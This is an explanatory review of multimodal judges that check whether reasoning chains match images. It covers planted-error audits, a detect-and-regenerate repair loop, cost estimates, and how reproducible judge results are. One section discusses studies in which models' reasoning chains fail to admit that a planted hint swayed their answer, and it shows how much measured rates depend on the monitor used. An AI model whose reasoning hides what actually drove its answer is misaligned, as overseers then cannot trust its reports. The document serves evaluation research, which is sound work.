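Models often fail to report edits that contradict what they expect. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban edited pictures to change a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures, but repeated the old count for 131 of those 138 after the edit. It may not have perceived the change, or it may have perceived it but trusted its expectations more. They leave this question open because the verdict is the same either way.

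They show that the two scores together can reveal how many edits a judge missed. Under their assumptions, the detection rate equals the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, and the rate of verdict changes after the edit equals the share of edited images that it reads correctly. Therefore

$$\text{share read before} - \text{share read after} = (\text{detection rate} - \text{VGS}) - \Pr(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding}).$$

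For InternVL3-8B on charts, this is (0.66 − 0.29) − 0, or 0.37. The judge read about 66% of the original charts correctly but only 29% of the edited ones.

The calculation assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim, and that both chains are equally plausible as text. It also assumes that a judge that misreads the original never reads it as the planted value. This last assumption fails for yes/no facts, because the planted value is the only possible misreading.

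### Results for nine judges

The audit used 100 questions from ChartQA (charts), 104 from HallusionBench (images that tend to provoke hallucinations), 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. The means in the table weight all four datasets equally. VisualPRM is a *trained step verifier*, a model trained to score each step of a reasoning chain.

| Judge | Mean VGS | Mean detection | ChartQA: VGS / detection | HallusionBench: VGS / detection |
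|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.94 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.44 / 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.30 / 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.66 | 0.15 / 0.58 |
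| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | −0.05 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.41 |

VisualPRM did better than every closed judge except Gemini-3.5-Flash, despite having only 8 billion parameters. Its lead over GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't depend on the two tiny datasets, since it also beat both models on ChartQA and HallusionBench. The VGS gap between VisualPRM and GPT-4o is clear on ChartQA, where the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.64 for VisualPRM and 0.16 to 0.38 for GPT-4o. On HallusionBench, their intervals overlap.

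Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model in the same line as the judge Uppaal and colleagues chose, caught only 21% of the planted visual errors on charts. It caught 82% of the planted logical errors there, which a judge can find without the image. On HallusionBench it caught 71% of the visual errors, so a team that validated it on one dataset would get a very misleading idea of how it performs on the other.

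Neither audit score reliably predicted how often a judge would choose a visually wrong chain. When Khanbayov and Kurban had judges pick the best of several candidate chains for each chart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, compared with 42% for VisualPRM and 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision.

### Low scores that are false alarms

Suppose an auditor rejects every judge whose VGS is below 0.20. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, Khanbayov and Kurban certify that rejecting the judge for ignoring the image would be a mistake, because its detection rate is above 0.5:

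| Judge and dataset | VGS | Detection rate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ScienceQA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 0.19 | 0.71 | 104 |
| InternVL3, HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.58 | 104 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.56 | 104 |
| InternVL3, MathVista | 0.06 | 0.56 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ChartQA | −0.05 | 0.51 | 100 |

Only the top two rows are convincing. "Certified" is too strong for the last four, because the certificate compares an estimated rate with 0.5 without accounting for sampling error. A rate of 0.58 on 104 questions has a 95% range of roughly 0.48 to 0.67, and the other three rates are closer to chance or come from fewer questions. When the researchers ran the five open-weight judges, including VisualPRM, without any image, one still reached 0.60 on HallusionBench.

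Even in the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, the judge had used the image, as its detection rate suggested. Its average rating fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual ratings rarely crossed the threshold between acceptance and rejection. The VGS counts only changes of verdict, so it did not reflect this drop.

These cases support the researchers' advice never to report VGS alone. The detection rate was higher than VGS in all 18 combinations on the two larger datasets, and at least as high in 35 of the 36 overall. The researchers had noticed this pattern before they worked out the theory behind it, so they wrote down a prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before testing it. The prediction held on all four datasets. The new judge did poorly on charts, though, with a VGS of 0.04 and a detection rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 and 0.63 for the older and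 slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### How far the audit reaches

All the errors are synthetic, and a generator's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The main evidence comes from two datasets. One of them, HallusionBench, uses yes/no facts, for which the calculation of missed edits doesn't strictly hold. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to include everyday photographs from the GQA dataset, but dropped it because only 70% of the edits passed human review after seven rounds of improvements. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors in everyday photographs, such as mistaking a coat for a dog.

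Eight of the nine judges are a generation behind the best current models. The exception, Gemini-3.5-Flash, has the highest scores, which suggests that newer judges may do better, but one model is weak evidence. Each condition also had only one run, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

One of their side experiments shows that wording can strongly affect a judge's scores. On MathVista, three of the four judges gave correct chains ending in "yes" about 7 to 9 points out of 10, but gave equally correct chains ending in "no" only about 3 to 5.

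### Errors the judge could have seen

A judge can miss a planted error because it misreads the image, or because it accepts the text even though it can read the image correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They change a visual detail in a correct response, such as a colour or a count, and check whether the judge still prefers the original. When it doesn't, they ask the judge directly about that detail. A wrong answer points to a perception problem, while a right answer means the judge had the information but didn't use it, which they call *response anchoring*.

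| Judge | Preferred the correct response | Failed, and misread the image | Failed, but could read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of the two untrained judges' failures involved anchoring. Both judges did much better when the altered response also contained bad reasoning, because they could then reject it on the text alone. The park example also shows that a model can fail to use what it can see when it acts as a judge.

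The researchers made the third judge in the table by training Flex-Judge further. They built about 3,000 training examples, each with a correct response, a copy with a visual error, and a copy with both a visual error and bad reasoning. The judge has to rank the three in that order. It gets a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly wrong orders, and 0 for the exact reverse or any output in the wrong format. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same example and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

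Training roughly halved the anchoring failures, from 14.1% to 7.6%. But the test errors were made by the same procedure as the training errors, so the judge may have partly learned to spot that kind of edit. Most of the gain on ordinary judging came from training on ordinary preference data, without the planted errors. In a comparison with 10,000 training samples per version, that data alone raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.404 to 0.454, and the full method raised it to 0.476. Park and colleagues don't report how the version trained only on ordinary data did on the perception test, and Khanbayov and Kurban didn't audit the trained judge.

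### A test to run before trusting a judge

A team can test its own judge with a planted-error check on unedited images, using the same prompt and kinds of images it will use in practice.

1. Collect about 200 reasoning chains from the team's own generator in which a person has confirmed that every perception step is true.
2. In a copy of each chain, change one perception step to a false value that sounds just as likely, and adjust later sentences so that the text stays consistent.
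3. Run the judge on both versions. Count a success when it flags the changed sentence and doesn't flag the original one. Counting by sentence also shows whether the judge finds the error in the right place, which was a weakness of the text-only judges that Mittal and Arike tested.
4. Run everything again without the images. If the success rate hardly falls, the judge is working from the text.

Running the judges without images can also reveal flaws in the test. In an early version of GroundJudge's ScienceQA questions, judges caught almost every planted error without seeing the picture. The false answer was usually missing from the multiple-choice options, so they could rule it out from the text alone. Khanbayov and Kurban found this flaw only because the scores without images were suspiciously high.

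Suppose the judge succeeds on 150 of 200 chains when it sees the images and on 30 when it doesn't. Its 75% success rate has a 95% range of about 69% to 81%, and most of that success depends on the image. With 16 chains, as in the MathVista part of the audit, the range would be roughly 50% to 90%. The 75% applies to planted errors, so it can't replace the sensitivity estimated from human labels when correcting a UPR.

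For the 50 errors the judge missed, the team can ask it directly about the relevant image detail, as Park and colleagues did. If it mostly answers wrongly, the team needs a judge with better vision. If it mostly answers correctly, a prompt that makes it describe the image before reading each claim may be enough. The team can test that prompt on the same 200 chains.

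## What does judging cost?

The planted-error test takes 800 calls to the judge, because it runs 200 chains in two versions, each with and without the image. The calls cost about $4.50 in total at current list prices. Measuring a generator is usually cheap, but the cost rises when a judge has to score every chain in a training run or check every answer before a user reads it.

### The price of one call

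Providers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens that it reads:

$$\text{cost} = (n_{\text{image}} + n_{\text{instructions}} + n_{\text{question}} + n_{\text{chain}}) \times p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{output}} \times p_{\text{out}}$$

Here each n is a number of tokens and each p is a price per token. The input includes the image, which Anthropic counts as one token per patch of 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. The instructions that Uppaal and colleagues gave their judge add about 360 tokens. The chains in their human study averaged 5.7 sentences, which might add another 150 to 200. With the question, the input comes to roughly 2,000 tokens.

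The prompt makes the judge describe the image and then copy out every sentence before labelling it, so the output is longer than a list of labels. A reasonable estimate for an average chain is 300 tokens, about half of them copied text.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One chain therefore costs 2,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 300 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.004 + $0.003, or $0.007. The same token counts give these bills for Anthropic's other current models:

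| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One chain | 3,500 chains | 800,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00035 | $1.23 | $280 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.007 | $24.50 | $5,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.014 | $49 | $11,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.028 | $98 | $22,400 |

None of these four models was in the human study, so the table compares prices only.

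The 3,500 chains are one pass over the three test sets that Uppaal and colleagues used: 2,200 questions from MMEvalPro, 1,000 from HallusionBench and 300 from MMVP. Repeating every UPR measurement in their main comparisons, with all four generators before and after repair, would take 8,800 chains and cost about $62 with Sonnet 5.5. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, costs 50% more, at list prices of $3 and $15 per million input and output tokens. Young (2026) paid a similar amount for text-only judging in *Lie to Me*, $48.99 for 10,276 verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.

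Two of the assumptions can change the price a lot. If the judge writes 1,500 tokens of its own reasoning before the labels, judging a chain costs $0.022 instead of $0.007. Large images matter less, because the provider shrinks them to a maximum size. Anthropic sets the limit at 1,568 tokens for some models and 4,784 for those that accept higher resolutions. An image at the higher limit would roughly double the cost of judging a chain. Other providers count image tokens differently. For example, OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for a 1024 × 1024 picture, which cost $0.0049 at $4 per million, before any text.

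The 800,000 chains represent a training run in which the generator answers 100,000 questions eight times each. Judging every chain costs $5,600. One run is rarely enough, and ten runs to tune the settings would cost $56,000. Training also has to wait for the verdicts, which adds about 11 hours per run if each verdict takes five seconds and 100 calls run at once.

Live checking costs money for as long as the service runs. A service that answers a million questions a day would pay $7,000 a day for a single verdict on each reasoning chain, and repairing the errors takes further calls.

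### The detect-and-regenerate loop

Uppaal and colleagues repair chains in a loop that alternates between the generator and the detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. The generator writes a full chain.
2. The detector reads the image, the question and the chain. If it finds no unfaithful sentence, the chain is finished. Otherwise it returns the first one, along with all the sentences before it.
3. The generator rewrites only that sentence. It sees the image, the question, the earlier sentences and the rejected one.
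4. The detector checks the new sentence. If it rejects the sentence, the generator tries again, up to three times in all.
5. The generator continues the chain from the new sentence, and the detector checks the continuation as in step 2. In the published algorithm, the last rewrite stays in the chain even if the detector rejected it.

The loop lowered the measured UPR for every generator and every test set:

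| Generator | Test set | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

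The UPR figures come from one Claude model grading repairs that another Claude model approved, so they probably overstate the improvement. Accuracy doesn't have that problem. ThinkLite-VL gained about 90 correct answers on each of the two larger test sets, which is too many to be chance. The changes on MMVP are harder to interpret because it has only 300 questions. OpenVLThinker lost nine correct answers there, and Ocean-R1 gained one.

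Some of the gain in accuracy may come from Claude's perception, passed on through its rejections, rather than from the generator looking at the image more carefully. HallusionBench questions have yes/no answers, so rejecting a sentence such as "the two lines are equally long" can give the answer away, and the generator then only has to write the opposite.

A team that pays for Claude to check each chain could pay about the same, or less, for Claude to answer the question directly. Uppaal and colleagues don't report how accurate Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be by itself on the same questions, so readers can't tell whether the loop is better than using Claude alone. The loop still makes sense for someone who needs the small generator's own reasoning, for example to study it or collect better chains for training.

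### How much of the effort is wasted

Uppaal and colleagues call the method "relatively efficient in practice". They give no running times, but they do count what happened to 5,532 sentences that the detector flagged. The generator repaired 2,096 of them at the first attempt, 794 at the second and 425 at the third, and never repaired the other 2,217. The total number of rewrites is

$$2{,}096 \times 1 + 794 \times 2 + 425 \times 3 + 2{,}217 \times 3 = 11{,}610.$$

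The sentences that were never repaired account for 6,651 of these rewrites, or 57%. Each rewrite requires another detector call, so most of the money spent on checking rewrites also went to these sentences.

The paper states that most fixable steps need only one regeneration, which is true of 63% of the repaired sentences. But one of its captions omits "fixable" and claims that one regeneration corrects most unfaithful steps and three correct over 90%. By the paper's own counts, one regeneration corrects 38% of all flagged sentences and three correct 60%.

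They also argue that the generator probably lacks the visual knowledge to repair the rest, so the failures mark a natural limit and not an inefficiency. That may explain why the rewrites fail, but the user still pays for three attempts on each of these sentences. The same counts show what a lower limit would have saved:

| Maximum attempts | Rewrites | Flagged sentences repaired | Success rate of the last attempt |
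|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,532 | 2,096 (38%) | 38% |
| 2 | 8,968 | 2,890 (52%) | 23% |
| 3 | 11,610 | 3,315 (60%) | 16% |

Stopping after two attempts would have kept 87% of the repairs for 77% of the rewrites. (This is approximate, since a different sentence at one point changes what the generator writes afterwards.)

The paper doesn't state which experiments these counts cover, and they look too high for the published ones. At about 3.3 perception steps per chain, ThinkLite-VL's rates imply roughly 1,800 unfaithful steps across the three test sets before repair and 630 after. Adding the other generators' runs on MMVP raises the first number to only about 2,000, well short of 5,532. Either the counts include other runs, or the detector flags many sentences that the judge would accept. In the second case, some of the sentences the generator "failed" to repair may have been correct from the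 start.

The cost per chain depends on which explanation is right. The detector reads each chain once. For every flagged sentence, it then checks 2.1 rewrites on average, plus one continuation. If it flags one sentence in every two chains, which fits ThinkLite-VL's UPR, it makes about 2.6 calls per chain, or $0.018 at the worked example's price. If all 5,532 flags came from 3,500 chains, it makes about six calls per chain, or $0.04. The calls must run one after another, with the generator writing in between, so a user waits for all of them.

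Uppaal and colleagues also describe the overhead as far lighter than retraining the generator or collecting new data. This is true for a few thousand questions, but the loop costs money on every question, whereas training is a one-time expense. At $0.018 per chain, the detector's fees exceed the $5,600 from the training example after about 310,000 questions, excluding the cost of the hardware that runs the generator.

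### Running the judge on one's own hardware

A team that runs an open-weight judge itself pays no price per token, but it needs hardware with a lot of memory. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so the 72 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-72B take 144 GB. The model needs more memory for intermediate results while it processes the image and text. Two A100 graphics processors with 80 GB each would leave 16 GB for that. The 7-billion-parameter generators take only 14 GB, so the judge needs about ten times as much memory as the model it checks.

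Storing each parameter in one byte halves the requirement to 72 GB. The rounding can change some verdicts, so the team should validate the compressed version rather than rely on the original's scores. Larger judges need more hardware. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but all 235 billion must still be loaded into memory. At two bytes each, they take 470 GB, which nearly fills six of the same processors.

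Whether renting processors is cheaper than paying per token depends on how many chains they get through:

$$\text{break-even chains per hour} = \frac{\text{rent per hour}}{\text{provider's price per chain}}$$

We assume that two processors rent for $4 an hour together, though actual rates depend on the provider and the contract. Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.007 per chain, so the processors would have to judge more than 571 chains an hour, or about one every six seconds, to be cheaper. To be cheaper than Haiku 5.5, they would have to judge more than three per second. The rent is also due while the processors are idle. If they work for only one hour in ten, the break-even rate in that hour rises tenfold, to about 5,700 chains. Renting therefore suits a training run with a steady stream of chains much better than occasional measurements.

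A team can also pay a hosting company by the token to run an open-weight model, so it needs no processors of its own. The formula for one call then applies with the host's prices. Young used all twelve open-weight models in his study this way, through a service called OpenRouter.

### Batch processing and caching

Anthropic halves its prices for requests submitted in a large batch, with the results collected later. Judging the 3,500 chains with Sonnet 5.5 would then cost about $12. The verdicts are the same, so the only drawback for a team that just wants to measure a UPR is the wait. The discount is useless for live checking, where somebody needs the verdict immediately. It also doesn't suit reinforcement learning when the training algorithm needs the rewards for one group of chains before it can generate the next, but it does work if the developers collect all the chains before training.

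Caching lowers the cost when the judge reads the same image several times. The provider stores the opening part of a request and charges much less for that part when a later request begins in exactly the same way, so the instructions, image and question have to come first and the chain last. On Sonnet 5.5, storing costs 1.25 times the normal input price and each later reading costs 0.05 times that price, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide. The stored part expires after five minutes unless another request uses it.

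In the training example, each question has eight chains, with 1,800 shared tokens and 200 more for each chain. The first call costs $0.0079, slightly more than usual, and the other seven cost about $0.0036 each. This cuts the cost per question by 41%, from $0.056 to $0.033, and the cost of the whole run from $5,600 to about $3,300.

The stored part becomes available to other requests only once the first response has started. If the developers send all eight requests at once, they pay the storage surcharge on each one and save nothing. The group then costs $0.063, more than it would without caching.

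Caching saves little in ordinary measurement, because each image appears with only one chain and requests share only the instructions. These run to about 360 tokens, below Sonnet 5.5's 512-token minimum for caching. The service processes such requests at the normal price without reporting an error, so a team could easily miss that it isn't saving money. Caching helps more in the repair loop, where the detector checks the same image again within seconds or minutes. At 2.6 calls per chain, it would save about a quarter of the cost.

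### Shorter calls, smaller images

Uppaal and colleagues have the judge label the whole chain in one call. A separate call for each sentence would send the image 5.7 times on average. Even if each call returned only a short label, this would cost about $0.023 per chain, more than three times as much as the single call. The single call may be less accurate, as it was in Mittal and Arike's text-only tests, but Uppaal and colleagues didn't compare the two formats for images.

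With caching, checking every sentence separately costs about $0.0076 per chain, nearly the same as one long call, if the calls for that chain follow each other and reuse the stored image. The remaining drawback is delay, because at least the first call has to begin its response before the others start.

Shortening the judge's output would also save money. If software numbered the sentences in advance, the judge could return only numbers and labels instead of copying the text, which accounts for about a fifth of the cost. This might make the judge more likely to attach a label to the wrong sentence, so a team should test it on labelled chains first. Leaving out the image description saves less, perhaps $0.0005 per chain, and it slightly lowered agreement with people in the human study.

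Shrinking the image is riskier. Halving the width and height of a 1024 × 1024 picture reduces it from 1,369 tokens to 361 and cuts the bill by 29%. But small labels, thin lines and distant objects may disappear, and the judge then can't check claims about them.

### A cheap model as a first filter

The largest savings come from having a cheap model read every chain and pass only the doubtful ones to the strong judge. The cost is

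$$\text{cost per chain} = c_{\text{filter}} + q \times c_{\text{judge}},$$

where q is the share of chains that the filter passes on. With Haiku 5.5 as the filter and Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the arrangement saves money as long as the filter passes on fewer than 95% of the chains.

The strong judge never sees the errors in the chains that the filter clears, so those errors are lost. The share of errors that the two models catch together is the share that the filter passes on, multiplied by the share of those that the judge catches. Suppose 300 of 1,000 chains contain an unfaithful step, and the judge catches 80% of the bad chains it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. A strict filter passes on 80% of the bad chains and 20% of the good ones, while a cautious filter passes on 95% and 50%. If the filter and the judge make unrelated mistakes, the results are:

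| Arrangement | Chains the judge reads | Cost | Bad chains caught | Good chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | $7.00 | 240 | 35 |
| Cautious filter | 635 | $4.80 | 228 | about 18 |
| Strict filter | 380 | $3.01 | 192 | 7 |

The strict filter cuts the cost by 57% but lowers the share of errors caught from 80% to 64%. It also removes most false alarms, because both models must now flag a good chain for one to occur. The filter could suit someone who wants to repair only clear errors, but it is a poor choice for comparing generators, since the measured rate would also depend on which generator's errors it misses. Calculating a UPR also requires the number of perception steps in every chain, so the filter would have to count them in the chains it clears.

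If the filter and the judge tend to miss the same errors, the filter clears fewer bad chains that the judge would have caught. In the extreme case, the 60 bad chains that the strict filter clears are the same 60 that the judge would have missed, so the pair still catches 240. Two models from the same family may come closer to this case.

Young's text-only study used simple word patterns as the first stage of judging. He gave models hints toward a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and checked whether the reasoning chain acknowledged the hint when the answer changed. If a chain contained a phrase like "the professor said", the filter counted it as acknowledging the hint and no judge read it. Three language models voted on the rest. The measured acknowledgement rate was 82.6% with this procedure and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 read every chain. For the professor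 hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. Word patterns can overcount because they also match chains that mention the professor without admitting that the opinion decided the answer.

The filter may not explain the whole gap, because the second stage and the comparison used different judges. For one kind of hint, the two-stage procedure even gave the lower rate. Young had no human labels either, so we can't tell which procedure was closer to the truth. Still, his figures show that a cheap first stage can shift a measured rate by far more than the sampling error for 10,276 cases.

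A team can estimate how many errors a filter misses by having the strong judge check a random sample, say 5%, of the chains the filter has cleared. In a training run of 800,000 chains with the strict filter, this adds about 25,000 verdicts and costs $174. With only 1,000 chains, the sample would contain 31 chains, about three of them bad, which is too few for a useful estimate. But judging all 1,000 without a filter costs only $7, so a filter is hardly worth using at that scale.

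## Who can use the judge, and can its results be repeated?

Anthropic no longer offers either Claude model that Uppaal and colleagues used. It retired their detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 19 February 2026 and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4 (which they call Claude 4 Sonnet), on 15 June, three months after the paper appeared in the EACL proceedings. Requests to retired models fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anyone repeating the measurements through Anthropic therefore needs a different judge, and may get different numbers from the same chains, images and prompt.

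### How long a judge stays available

Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from many developers. Bedrock sets its own end dates, which AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and an earlier version of the page, AWS's *Model lifecycle*, list by region:

| Model | Announced by Anthropic | End at Anthropic | End on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
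| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 30 July 2026 (US government regions), 13 November 2026 (London and Mumbai) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 |

The third model is the Claude judge from Khanbayov and Kurban's audit. Anthropic had announced that it would retire Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Uppaal and colleagues' preprint came out in December 2025. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and users of Sonnet 4 got 62 days. It recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for both judges, but nobody seems to have compared that model's judgments with human labels of visual faithfulness.

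Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It concedes that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models public again "at some point".

Bedrock's later dates help existing customers more than people who want to check someone else's result. Once AWS marks a model as "legacy", new customers can't use it, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. The price may also rise. AWS normally keeps a model in this state for at least six months, but its table lists only 34 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in London. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS gives six months' notice in most cases and 45 days' in the rest.

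OpenAI also retires models. Its *Deprecations* page records a notice of 22 April 2026 about a group of older models, and its forum post *Deprecation notice* lists the first shutdowns for 23 July, three months later. Training a custom judge on OpenAI's service doesn't avoid the problem, because a fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI withdraws its base model. From 6 January 2027, even active customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs.

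Both companies have used dated model names, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514, so that users can *pin* a version, or keep calling it after a newer one comes out. Pinning protects a study from an unnoticed change of judge until the company retires that version. After that, the same request returns an error, as described on the website Private DevOps for OpenAI's dated models. Microsoft's Azure service, which also sells OpenAI's models, retires them on a separate schedule.

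Uppaal and colleagues identify their Claude judges by name and link to Anthropic's web pages, but don't give dated versions. This does little harm here, because Anthropic lists only one version of each. If they had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, readers couldn't have told whether the judge was the June 2024 or the October 2024 version.

### Randomness in the verdicts

Even a judge that is still available can label the same chain differently on two runs. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the draw is:

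$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Two related settings limit which tokens it can pick. The top_k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Researchers who want repeatable verdicts usually set the temperature to 0. This removes most of the variation, but the output can still differ between runs because small rounding differences can change which token scores highest.

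Anthropic has removed all three settings from version 2026-10-21 of its API, the interface through which programs call its models, and requests that include any of them return an error. Earlier API versions already rejected any value except the default for Claude 4.7 and later models, so the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, cannot be run at temperature 0. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, which can make the judge's instructions clearer but can't make random draws repeatable.

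Variation between runs matters more if one needs the individual labels than if one needs only the overall rate (UPR). Suppose a test set has 1,000 perception steps. The judge always gives 900 of them the same label, but flags each of the other 100 with a probability of one half. The number of flags among those 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so the UPR has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About 95% of runs would have a UPR within 1 point of the average, but any two runs would disagree on roughly 50 steps.

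The overall rate would be stable enough to show a large improvement, but not to rank ThinkLite-VL (8.4%) and Ocean-R1 (8.2%) on MMVP. The real variation could be larger than in this example, since the judge labels all the sentences of a chain in one call and one label may influence the next. Averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2 points, but it wouldn't correct errors that the judge makes every time.

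The repair loop is harder to repeat. If the detector accepts a sentence on one run and rejects it on the next, the generator continues from different text and the two chains diverge.

### A new judge gives a new number

The most detailed evidence on changing the judge comes from text-only research and doesn't concern visual faithfulness. Young's hint study measured how often a reasoning chain admits that a hint influenced the answer. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), tests how much that rate depends on the classifier. On the same 10,276 chains from twelve open-weight models, the two-stage procedure (word patterns, then a vote of three models) had given 82.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 had given 69.7%. The companion paper adds a result for the first stage alone, a set of 38 word patterns, which gave 74.4%.

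The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Four of the twelve show the range:

| Model | Word patterns | Patterns and vote (rank) | Claude Sonnet 4 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

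The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

These differences are systematic. For hints that quoted someone's opinion, such as a professor's, the two-stage procedure accepted 883 chains that Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that Sonnet 4 accepted. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.06 for these hints and only 0.42 even for the type of hint with the best agreement.

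Much of the gap comes from differences in how strict the classifiers are. Suppose a chain mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and reaches B too. The word patterns count it as faithful because it mentions the hint. Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, so it could count the same chain as unfaithful. Young considers both readings defensible. Because the comparison changes both the judge and the question, it can't show how much the rate would change if a team kept its prompt and replaced only the model.

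The 74.4% is also less certain than the other two figures. It matches the paper's results by model, but the results by type of hint average about 82%. If 82% is right, the vote added almost nothing to the word patterns. The gap between the two-stage procedure and Sonnet 4 isn't affected, because their rates match in both breakdowns.

Khanbayov and Kurban's audit of visual judges comes closer to comparing a judge with its direct replacement. Gemini-3.5-Flash caught 87% of the planted errors on average, compared with 65% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Qwen3-VL-8B caught far fewer errors on charts than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A successor can be better or worse than the judge it replaces, and either change distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a generator's true error rate is 10% and both the old and the new judge wrongly flag 5% of correct steps. If the old judge catches 65% of real errors and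 the new one catches 87%, the measured UPR rises from 11.0% to 13.2%, and the generator seems to have got worse although only the judge has changed.

Young recommends publishing the classifier's full prompt, applying at least two classifiers to the same data, and reporting the range of results instead of a single rate. He also warns against comparing rates from papers that used different classifiers. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%, while Young's classifiers gave 74.8% and 94.8%. The earlier study also used a different prompt and model version, so the classifier may explain only part of the gap.

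### Where the images may go

A closed judge can only check images that the user is allowed to send to its provider. A hospital that must keep scans on its own machines can't use one. If the scans may leave the hospital but not the country, the hospital can use a closed judge only if the provider processes them in that country.

Bedrock can process a request within one region, anywhere within a larger area such as the EU, or anywhere in the world. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* shows that this judge was never available with single-region processing. A request from Frankfurt could run in Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris, and a request from Tel Aviv could run in any of these or in Frankfurt. A German hospital could have used the judge if its rules allowed processing elsewhere in the EU, but not if they required processing in Germany. The restriction also applies to newer Claude models, which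 AWS offers through the same kind of routing, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*.

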